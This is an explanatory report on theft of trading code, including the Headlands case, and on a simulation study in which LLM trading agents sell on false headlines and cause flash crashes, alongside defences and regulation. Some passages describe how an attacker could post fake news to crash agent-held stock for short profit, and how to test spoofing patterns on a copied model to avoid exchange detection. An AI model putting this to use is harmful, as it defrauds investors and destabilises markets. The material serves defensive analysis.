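Headlands says it spent more than $1 billion developing the code, according to Dolmetsch. It calls its price-forecasting models "alphas" and the smaller functions inside them "atoms". Headlands alleges in a civil suit, first filed in 2023, that Ho secretly founded a rival firm, One R Squared, in spring 2021, about four months before leaving. Headlands and the prosecutors allege that Ho copied code into the new firm's software and disguised it with cosmetic changes.

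Headlands also alleges that Tower Research Capital, a large high-frequency trading firm, put $15 million into One R Squared and handled its trades. Prosecutors have not accused Tower of wrongdoing, and Tower says Headlands has produced no evidence that Tower's code contains any Headlands code. The civil suit is on hold until the criminal case ends.

Ho's lawyers say that Ho wrote the code for One R Squared and that the atoms and alphas were not trade secrets. They also argue that trading code, which one of them compared to an open can of Coke, loses its value quickly.

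On June 1, 2026, Judge Jeannette Vargas refused to dismiss the charge. She found only that the indictment was specific enough, not that Ho had stolen anything. WilmerHale reports that she also ordered prosecutors to identify the code they meant, after they had given the defence a list of 61 items and replaced it three days later with a different list of 54 files.

At a hearing in September, an FBI expert testified that One R Squared's code derived from Headlands' code. According to Lee's (2026) courtroom notes in *Extra*, the expert compared the two to textbooks with the same chapters and sections. In both sets of code, for example, the programmer had written one third as a decimal with 15 threes. The expert said the developer's choices had matched 32 times.

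Fifteen threes are weak evidence on their own, because the usual format for decimal numbers holds about that many digits. Thirty-two matches are much stronger evidence if they are independent. If each had an even chance of occurring by coincidence, the chance of all 32 would be about one in 4.3 billion. But many of the matches could have one innocent cause if both programs followed the same textbook or common practice. The judge said the key question was whether the code was unique or whether 20 or so other firms used it. The expert had no training in financial markets, and Headlands had chosen which of its files to compare.

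The court moved the trial from September to November to decide whether a defence witness could testify, according to Law360's *Quantitative Trader's Trade Secret Trial Pushed To November*. On November 5, Ho told the jury that the new venture had not used any secret recipe (Law360's *Quant Trader Denies Using Stolen Recipe At Code Theft Trial*). At that point, no court had found that Ho stole the code.

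An earlier prosecution shows how uncertain such cases can be. In 2010, a jury convicted Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer, of stealing the bank's high-frequency trading code. After he had served a year in prison, an appeals court overturned the conviction, partly because the law then covered only products made for interstate commerce and Goldman never meant to sell its software. Congress changed the law later in the year of that ruling. In a case outside trading, a judge in 2026 upheld a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but overturned the espionage convictions (Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

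### How theft affects other traders

A stolen strategy can become less profitable for its owner as soon as the thief uses it. Headlands' complaint gives a hypothetical example in which an alpha predicts that platinum and palladium futures will fall at 2:30 on Tuesday afternoons and recover two minutes later. Headlands sells at 2:29 and buys back at 2:31. If someone with a copy sells at 2:28 and buys back at 2:30, those trades move the price first, so Headlands sells for slightly less and pays more to buy back. Headlands claims that Ho's firm made the same trades before Headlands could, costing it tens of millions of dollars a month. No court has confirmed that figure.

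Copying a strategy also crowds more money into the same trades. A perfect copy adds an agent to the market without increasing the effective number of independent agents. If the strategy goes wrong, the owner and the thief try to sell to the same few buyers, and other holders of the asset lose money too.

An attacker can also use a copy of a model to practice adversarial evasion. The attacker can test thousands of patterns of fake orders on the copy and place only the most promising one in the market, which makes the exchange less likely to notice. This does not always require theft, because the patterns that Nehemya and colleagues built for one forecasting model also worked on others.

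### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | Against copied files | Against queries | Against inference from trades | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and logs | Prevents some theft and helps prove the rest | Limits who can ask | None | Slower research |
| Secure hardware | Keeps out cloud staff and many hackers | None | None | Delay and harder maintenance |
| Query limits | None | Slow it down | None | Honest heavy users |
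| Less detailed outputs | None | Slow it down | None | Less useful answers |
| Watermarks | Help prove theft | Weak | None | Occasional odd decisions |
| Randomised orders | None | None | Make it harder | Some worse prices |

Access control is the best protection against insiders, but developers have to read code to work on it. A firm can divide the code so that someone who works on one forecasting model sees only the outputs of the others, though this makes it harder for colleagues to reuse each other's work or catch each other's mistakes. Firms can also end up allowing broad access, as Two Sigma did with a database that many employees could edit.

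Logs of who opened and downloaded each file cannot stop a determined employee, but they are valuable in court. WilmerHale describes two recent cases in which judges dismissed claims because companies had described their secrets only in broad terms. In one, the judge let a claim about a partnership agreement go ahead because the company could identify particular files that a departing employee had taken. A trading firm should therefore keep dated hashes of its important files. It should also enforce its confidentiality agreements consistently, since the employer's failure to do so counted against it in the Kansas case.

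Secure hardware encrypts a model while it runs, so that even the computer's administrator should not be able to read the weights. This is most useful on rented machines. However, researchers have repeatedly found flaws in this hardware, and the encryption does not prevent theft by an employee with authorised access or a customer who uses queries to copy the model. Encryption can also add a delay, which matters to the fastest traders.

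Query limits slow a thief down. At 20 answers a day, collecting 1,700 takes 85 days, and the strategy may have changed by then. A thief with ten accounts needs only eight and a half days, so the service also has to look for accounts with similar queries.

Less detailed answers also slow a thief down. If a model can buy or sell any number of shares up to 1,000, or hold, it has 2,001 possible answers, and each can reveal up to 11 bits. Withholding the number of shares reduces this to 1.58 bits, but the customer then has to decide how much to trade. A written explanation of each decision is even riskier because it may include the rule itself.

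A *watermark* is a harmless peculiarity, such as an unusual response to a secret input, that the owner plants in a model to identify copies. It works like a backdoor owned by the model's owner. Someone who copies the weights usually copies the watermark too, but an imitator who never sees the secret input has no reason to learn the response. Chen and colleagues found that their method could copy watermarked models without the watermark exposing the copies. In source code, an owner can plant odd but harmless constants, which would be stronger evidence of copying than the accidental similarities in the Headlands case, although a thief who rewrites the code may remove them.

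Randomised order execution hides a strategy's timing. Suppose an agent sells 6,000 shares in orders of 100, one every minute. After ten orders, an observer recognises the pattern and sells ahead of the rest. If this lowers the price of the remaining 5,000 shares by two cents, the agent loses $100. Varying the size and timing of the orders makes the next one harder to predict, although the broker still sees every order. An agent that is selling on urgent news may lose more by waiting.

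Behzadan and Hsu propose randomising the trading agent's decisions, within a limit on the expected loss, but they did not test this. For example, if the best trade has an expected profit of $10, the second-best has $8 and the owner accepts a loss of up to $3, the agent picks one of the two at random. This costs an average of $1, or a tenth of the profit. Random choices make the agent's next trade harder to predict, but a thief who learns to choose randomly between the same two trades would also earn $9 on average. The inequality in the published algorithm also appears to be reversed, so an owner who copied it exactly would allow trades whose expected loss exceeds the limit.

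## Market crashes caused by similar agents, and the limits that prevent them

Trading agents with different owners can end up making the same trades without any theft or copying. If they use similar models and read the same news, they can all sell the same share within minutes, and their combined selling can crash its price.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* provides the most direct evidence. Wang and Saxena first measured how three language models respond to false news, then put hundreds of agents that respond in the same way into a simulated market.

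### Three models and four old hoaxes

Wang and Saxena tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They told each model that it held 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or ExxonMobil, and gave it the last five minutes of prices. In half the cases they added an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. They also varied the recent price change, from a 6% fall to a 6% rise, and whether the position was new or had already lost 3%. Each model answered each of the 108 resulting situations three times.

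DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case with the headline, and Luna sold in 77%. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. DeepSeek and Luna also usually sold when the headline was about a cut to the company's profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation. A prompt that imitated a trading team, with analysts and a cautious risk manager, made little difference.

Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases where the price had just fallen by 6% and its position was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if its position was new, but sometimes sold if its position was losing money.

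The same models then read four hoaxes that had moved real markets: the Emulex press release, the AP tweet, a 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, and a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug maker Eli Lilly. The table shows how often each model sold.

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AP tweet, without Obama's name | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
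| Pentagon explosion | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Eli Lilly tweet | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions about the two explosions, and in 307 of those it replied that the news needed confirmation. It did not wait for confirmation of the press release. An owner who tested Luna only on the AP tweet would have thought it much safer than it was.

### The rules of the simulated market

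The simulated market has one share, whose true value stays at $100. It runs for an hour in steps of one second, and each second the price changes by

−λ × (shares sold − shares bought) + noise

λ is the price impact of a single share. In a calm market it is $0.0004, so a sale of 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. If the price has swung a lot in the past minute, λ can rise up to fivefold, because buyers tend to withdraw from volatile markets. The noise is typically about one cent.

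Value traders know that the share is worth $100. They buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below that, and sell at the same rate for every dollar it is above.

Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and decides every 240 seconds, which is about how long TradingAgents takes. The agents start at different times, so their orders are spread over four minutes. An agent buys, sells or holds with the probabilities measured for its model, and when it sells, it sells everything in one order.

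Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks begins:

1. **False headline.** The report of an SEC investigation reaches about 14 in 15 agents. Without any agents in the market, it lowers the price by 0.1%.
2. **Sell program.** A large seller gets rid of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, with no false news. Without agents, the price falls 2.6%.
3. **Outside crash.** A large seller gets rid of 220,000 shares over five minutes. Without agents, the price falls 9.2% and recovers within minutes, much like the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US markets fell about 9% and recovered within the hour.

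Wang and Saxena call any fall of at least 5% below the true value a flash crash. They ran most settings 50 times.

### Why the speed of selling matters

The price stops falling when the value traders buy shares as fast as others sell them. If others sell *s* shares a second, this happens when

*s* = 80 × (100 − price)

so the price settles *s*/80 dollars below its true value. The sell program's 120,000 shares over ten minutes are 200 a second, which gives a fall of $2.50. The outside crash is 733 shares a second, which gives $9.17. Both are close to the simulated results.

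Four hundred agents own 120,000 shares between them, the same number as the sell program. But if they all sell within one four-minute round of decisions, they sell 500 shares a second, and the price settles about $6.25 below its value. (The true figure is slightly lower, because a few agents never see the headline.)

The simulated fall was even larger, about 9.6%. Orders arrive in blocks of 300 shares, and several blocks sometimes arrive close together. The resulting price swings also raise λ, so a block that would move the price by 12 cents in a calm market can move it by up to 60 cents here.

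In runs with 200 agents, the agents' average rate of selling implies a fall of only about $3, yet the headline caused a flash crash in 93% of runs. No run crashed when λ was held at its calm-market value, so the crashes depended on liquidity becoming thinner.

### Crashes with and without an attacker

When the market contained 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline rarely caused a flash crash (2% of runs). The rate rose to 30% for 150 agents and 92% for 200. Luna and Gemini gave similar results, and the market crashed in every run that had at least 300 agents, whichever model they used.

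In a typical run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. The owners lost 5.2% of their holdings because their agents sold most of the shares near the lowest price. An attacker who had sold the share short before posting the headline would have made money without hacking any agents.

The Emulex press release was as effective as the invented headline, causing a flash crash in 92% of runs with 200 agents of any of the three models. The AP tweet caused a crash in every run with 300 DeepSeek or Gemini agents, but had no effect on a market of Luna agents.

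Agents that sell when prices fall can cause a crash without any false news. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the 2.6% fall caused by the sell program became a flash crash in 94% of runs. Gemini agents did nearly as much damage only when there were 800 of them, and Luna agents did none. In the outside crash, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2% to 17.3%, and 800 deepened it to 23.7%.

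The Gemini result is uncertain because each probability comes from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the sell program into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%. The depth of the outside crash with 400 DeepSeek agents varied much less, from 15.8% to 18.1%.

Faster models would make crashes worse. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash reached 35.9%, because more of them sold while the price was still falling.

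### Halts, hard limits and corroboration

An *automatic halt* freezes an agent's orders after a sharp price move, without waiting for the model. In the simulation, the halt starts when a one-minute price drop exceeds three times the usual one-minute variation, and it lasts ten minutes.

*Hard limits* are caps on position or loss that ordinary code enforces and the model cannot override. In the simulation, no agent may own more than 300 shares, and an agent that has lost 3% must stop trading. No second source confirms the false headline, so agents that require confirmation ignore it.

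The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt, hard limits and corroboration | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| *No agents in the market* | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

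The automatic halt worked against all three shocks. Under the market's rules, a price drop of roughly 20 cents triggers it, so two agents selling in quick succession can freeze all the other agents' orders.

Hard limits were less effective after the headline because the first agents to sell had not yet lost anything. The limits stopped the remaining agents only once the price had fallen about 3%, and 6% of runs still had a flash crash.

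Corroboration stopped the false headline completely but did nothing against the other two shocks. In those, the agents were reacting to a real price drop, which a second price feed would have confirmed.

Corroboration also has to work for nearly every agent. It could fail for some of them if, for example, a second outlet copies the first. When corroboration failed for half of 400 agents, the market crashed in 88% of runs, about as often as with 200 unprotected agents. When the halt and hard limits were also in place, the market did not crash in any run.

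Wang and Saxena recommend adding the automatic halt and the hard limits first. The two complement each other because a price that falls too slowly to trigger the halt still reaches the loss limit.

### Why the exchange pause never started

US exchanges already pause trading in a share after a sharp move, under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large companies, the price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. (These are the price bands that the CTA's feed got wrong in 2024.)

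In 300 runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents, the pause never started. The agents sold over four minutes, and the five-minute average fell along with the price. Suppose a share trades at $100 for a minute and then slides steadily to $92 over the next four. Its five-minute average is

(1 × $100 + 4 × $96) / 5 = $96.80

The lower limit is 5% below the average price, or $91.96, so the share has lost 8% without reaching it. If the price had dropped that far within a few seconds, the average would still have been close to $100, so the price would have hit the limit at about $95 and the pause would have started 15 seconds later.

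The pause started about twice per run in the outside crash and reduced the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents from 17.3% to 12.9%. It is therefore useful against sudden selling, but an owner should not count on it to stop a large group of slow agents.

### Why a loss limit should stop an agent from selling

In the simulation, when agents used ordinary stop-loss orders to sell at a 3% loss instead of halting, the share lost more than half its price after 400 of 450 shocks.

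Suppose all 400 agents bought at about $100, so their stop-losses trigger at about $97. The first few sales push the price below the other agents' trigger levels, so they sell too. If they all sold in the same second, the price would fall by 120,000 × $0.0004, or $48, even before liquidity thinned. The automatic halt did not help because the stop-loss orders bypassed it.

A collapse of that size is probably unrealistic, because real owners choose different trigger levels and the exchange pause is good at catching such sudden falls. But the mechanism is real, and agents with the same default settings could easily share a trigger level.

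This puts an owner's interests in conflict with the market's. An ordinary stop-loss may save an owner from a large loss, and it does little harm to the market if the share is heavily traded and few other agents hold it. A limit that only stops the agent leaves the owner holding shares that may keep falling, so it should also alert a person who can decide what to do.

To test whether a trading halt traps investors when bad news is true, Wang and Saxena permanently lowered the share's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

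The owners whose trading was halted still took the 8% loss. If the news had been the first sign of a bankruptcy, holding the shares would have been much worse than selling them near the bottom.

### Mixed models, varied timing and split orders

Diversity among agents is an alternative to controls, and the simulation gives a rough idea of how much it can help. The table shows how often the false headline caused a flash crash when Wang and Saxena changed one thing at a time. The agents followed DeepSeek's answers except where the models were mixed.

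| Change | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92–93% | 100% |
| Agents divided between the three models | 92% | 100% |
| Prompts describing five kinds of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Each sale split into two orders | 13–17% | 100% |
| Each sale split into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% |
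| Decisions every 1 to 10 minutes, different for each agent | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the models did not help with this headline because all three sell on it. Mixing did help in the outside crash because the Luna agents did not react to prices. With the mix, 400 agents deepened the fall to 12.8% instead of 17.3%.

Varying the prompts reduced the crashes with 200 agents, but one of the five investor types was a momentum trader, who sells when prices fall. With that prompt included, 400 Luna agents turned the sell program into a flash crash in every run, although they never did so when they all shared one ordinary prompt.

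Varied timing was the most effective change, but with 600 agents the market still crashed in 97% of runs. Most of these changes raise the number of agents needed for a crash without removing the cause. A deeper market does the same. A crash became nearly certain with 600 agents in a market twice as deep, 1,500 in one five times as deep, and 3,000 in one ten times as deep.

The automatic halt and hard limits were more reliable. In all 15 settings that Wang and Saxena tried, including several not listed here, the two controls kept the average fall within 1.1 percentage points of what it would have been without agents.

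### The cost of false halts

Agents can also set off the halt when there is no shock. Over an hour, 400 DeepSeek agents set it off 0.6 times on average. Gemini agents, which trade more, set it off 2.4 times, enough to freeze their orders for up to 24 minutes.

Raising the fall needed to start a halt from three to five times the usual variation reduced false halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. The halt and hard limits still kept every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the level without agents.

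With both controls, the Gemini agents' trading on a quiet day fell by more than half. Each agent started with 300 shares, so the 300-share cap stopped them from buying, which caused much of the drop. Raising the cap to 600 restored their trading to its usual level and barely weakened the protection. An owner should therefore try out the limits on ordinary days as well as in simulated crashes.

### What a market with one share leaves out

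The number of agents needed for a crash is the least reliable result. Wang and Saxena note that 1,500 agents are enough to crash the market with five times the depth, and that this is about 1% of the number of agentic accounts at Robinhood. But each simulated agent holds $30,000 of a single stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood holds about $1,700 in total. Together, the 1,500 agents own $45 million of shares, nearly a fifth of all the money in Robinhood's agentic accounts.

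Even the 200 agents in the original market together own $6 million of the same stock. To match that, about 3,500 average Robinhood accounts would have to put all their money into one thinly traded company. A popular small company could attract this much money, but that condition is much harder to meet than having a few hundred agents.

The price always recovers because the value traders always know the true value, never run out of money and keep buying throughout the crash. In a real crash, buyers may not know whether the bad news is true. If they did not buy, the price could fall further and take longer to recover.

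A single share cannot show how a crash spreads to other shares. Real investors who lose money on one share may have to sell others, and programs that trade index funds pass price changes from one company to the next. On the other hand, real markets have many kinds of traders, who might buy from the agents before the price falls far.

The halt might also work less well in a real market. It stops purchases as well as sales, and in the simulation the value traders could replace any lost buyers. If many firms' automated buyers halted together, the halt could cause the kind of shortage the FSB warned about.

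In most runs, the agents drew their decisions from the recorded answers. As a check, Luna made a new decision for each agent in the ten minutes after the headline in 15 other runs, based on prices that earlier sales had already moved. The market crashed in nine of the ten runs with 200 agents and all five with 400. These results matched those from the recorded answers, which supports the way the simulation models the agents.

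The experiment is therefore good evidence that similar agents can turn one headline into a crash and that simple rules outside the model can prevent it, but weak evidence of how likely such a crash is in any particular share today.

### Order controls that the law already requires

Some limits outside the trading program are already compulsory for professional firms. Under Rule 15c3-5, the SEC requires US brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, or that appear to be mistakes. The SEC brought its first case under this rule in 2013, against Knight Capital.

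The broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, although the SEC lets it assign some to another registered broker. It may use another company's risk software if it checks it properly and stays in control of it, according to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*. The broker therefore cannot use a customer's language model as its safeguard.

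A European Union regulation called RTS 6 requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them. The firms must also be able to immediately cancel any or all of their unfilled orders, a feature called a kill function.

Wang and Saxena argue that the academic designs fall short of what regulators already expect from older trading programs. This criticism is fair, since their code audit found missing limits.

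But obeying both rules would probably not have prevented the simulated crash. Each agent sold 300 shares that its owner held, so no order exceeded a credit limit or looked like a mistake. Neither rule requires a broker to freeze a customer's agent when prices fall, or to check whether the news behind an order is true. A kill function could have stopped the selling, but someone would have had to use it within about four minutes.

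### Who has to apply the limits to a customer's agent

A broker that sends a retail customer's orders to the market must apply the controls in Rule 15c3-5, whether a person or an agent wrote the orders. Responsibility for other controls is much less clear, because the customer, the broker and the model's developer could each leave them to someone else.

US regulators have mostly said that existing rules still apply. The SEC and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, both say that a firm's duties stay the same when it uses generative AI, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and that the SEC would not dictate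 which models firms use.

That principle covers an agent that a broker builds into its own app. It doesn't settle who has deployed the agent when one company develops it, a customer connects it and a broker gives it access. Brokers state in their disclosures that they do not supervise, monitor or audit such agents, as Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, pointed out in a June letter to Atkins.

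In the letter, Foster, Sherman and several colleagues asked 13 questions and requested answers by July 31. Among other things, they asked whether connecting an outside agent reduces a broker's duties to the customer, whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on positions and order sizes, and whether it had studied herding among agents with similar training. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai (2026), found no public reply by August 13, and none appears to have been published since.

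It is also unsettled whether an agent that trades by itself is giving "investment advice" in the legal sense. If it is, the adviser could be the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) says the SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, and that the outcomes could be litigated for years.

FINRA has given more practical advice, but mainly about agents that brokers use in their own work. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, track its decisions, restrict what it can do and involve a person. FINRA's next annual report, published on December 7, 2026, goes further by suggesting that firms keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems altogether and make clear who has the authority to shut the agents down, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private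 credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). Meanwhile, some brokers are opening their trading systems to customers' agents.

Brokers are best placed to apply an automatic halt and hard limits to these agents because they can see every customer's positions and orders. Neither control requires a broker to judge the news or inspect the model. Robinhood's dedicated accounts and optional trade approvals limit what one customer can lose, but they do not cap how many customers' agents can sell the same stock at once.
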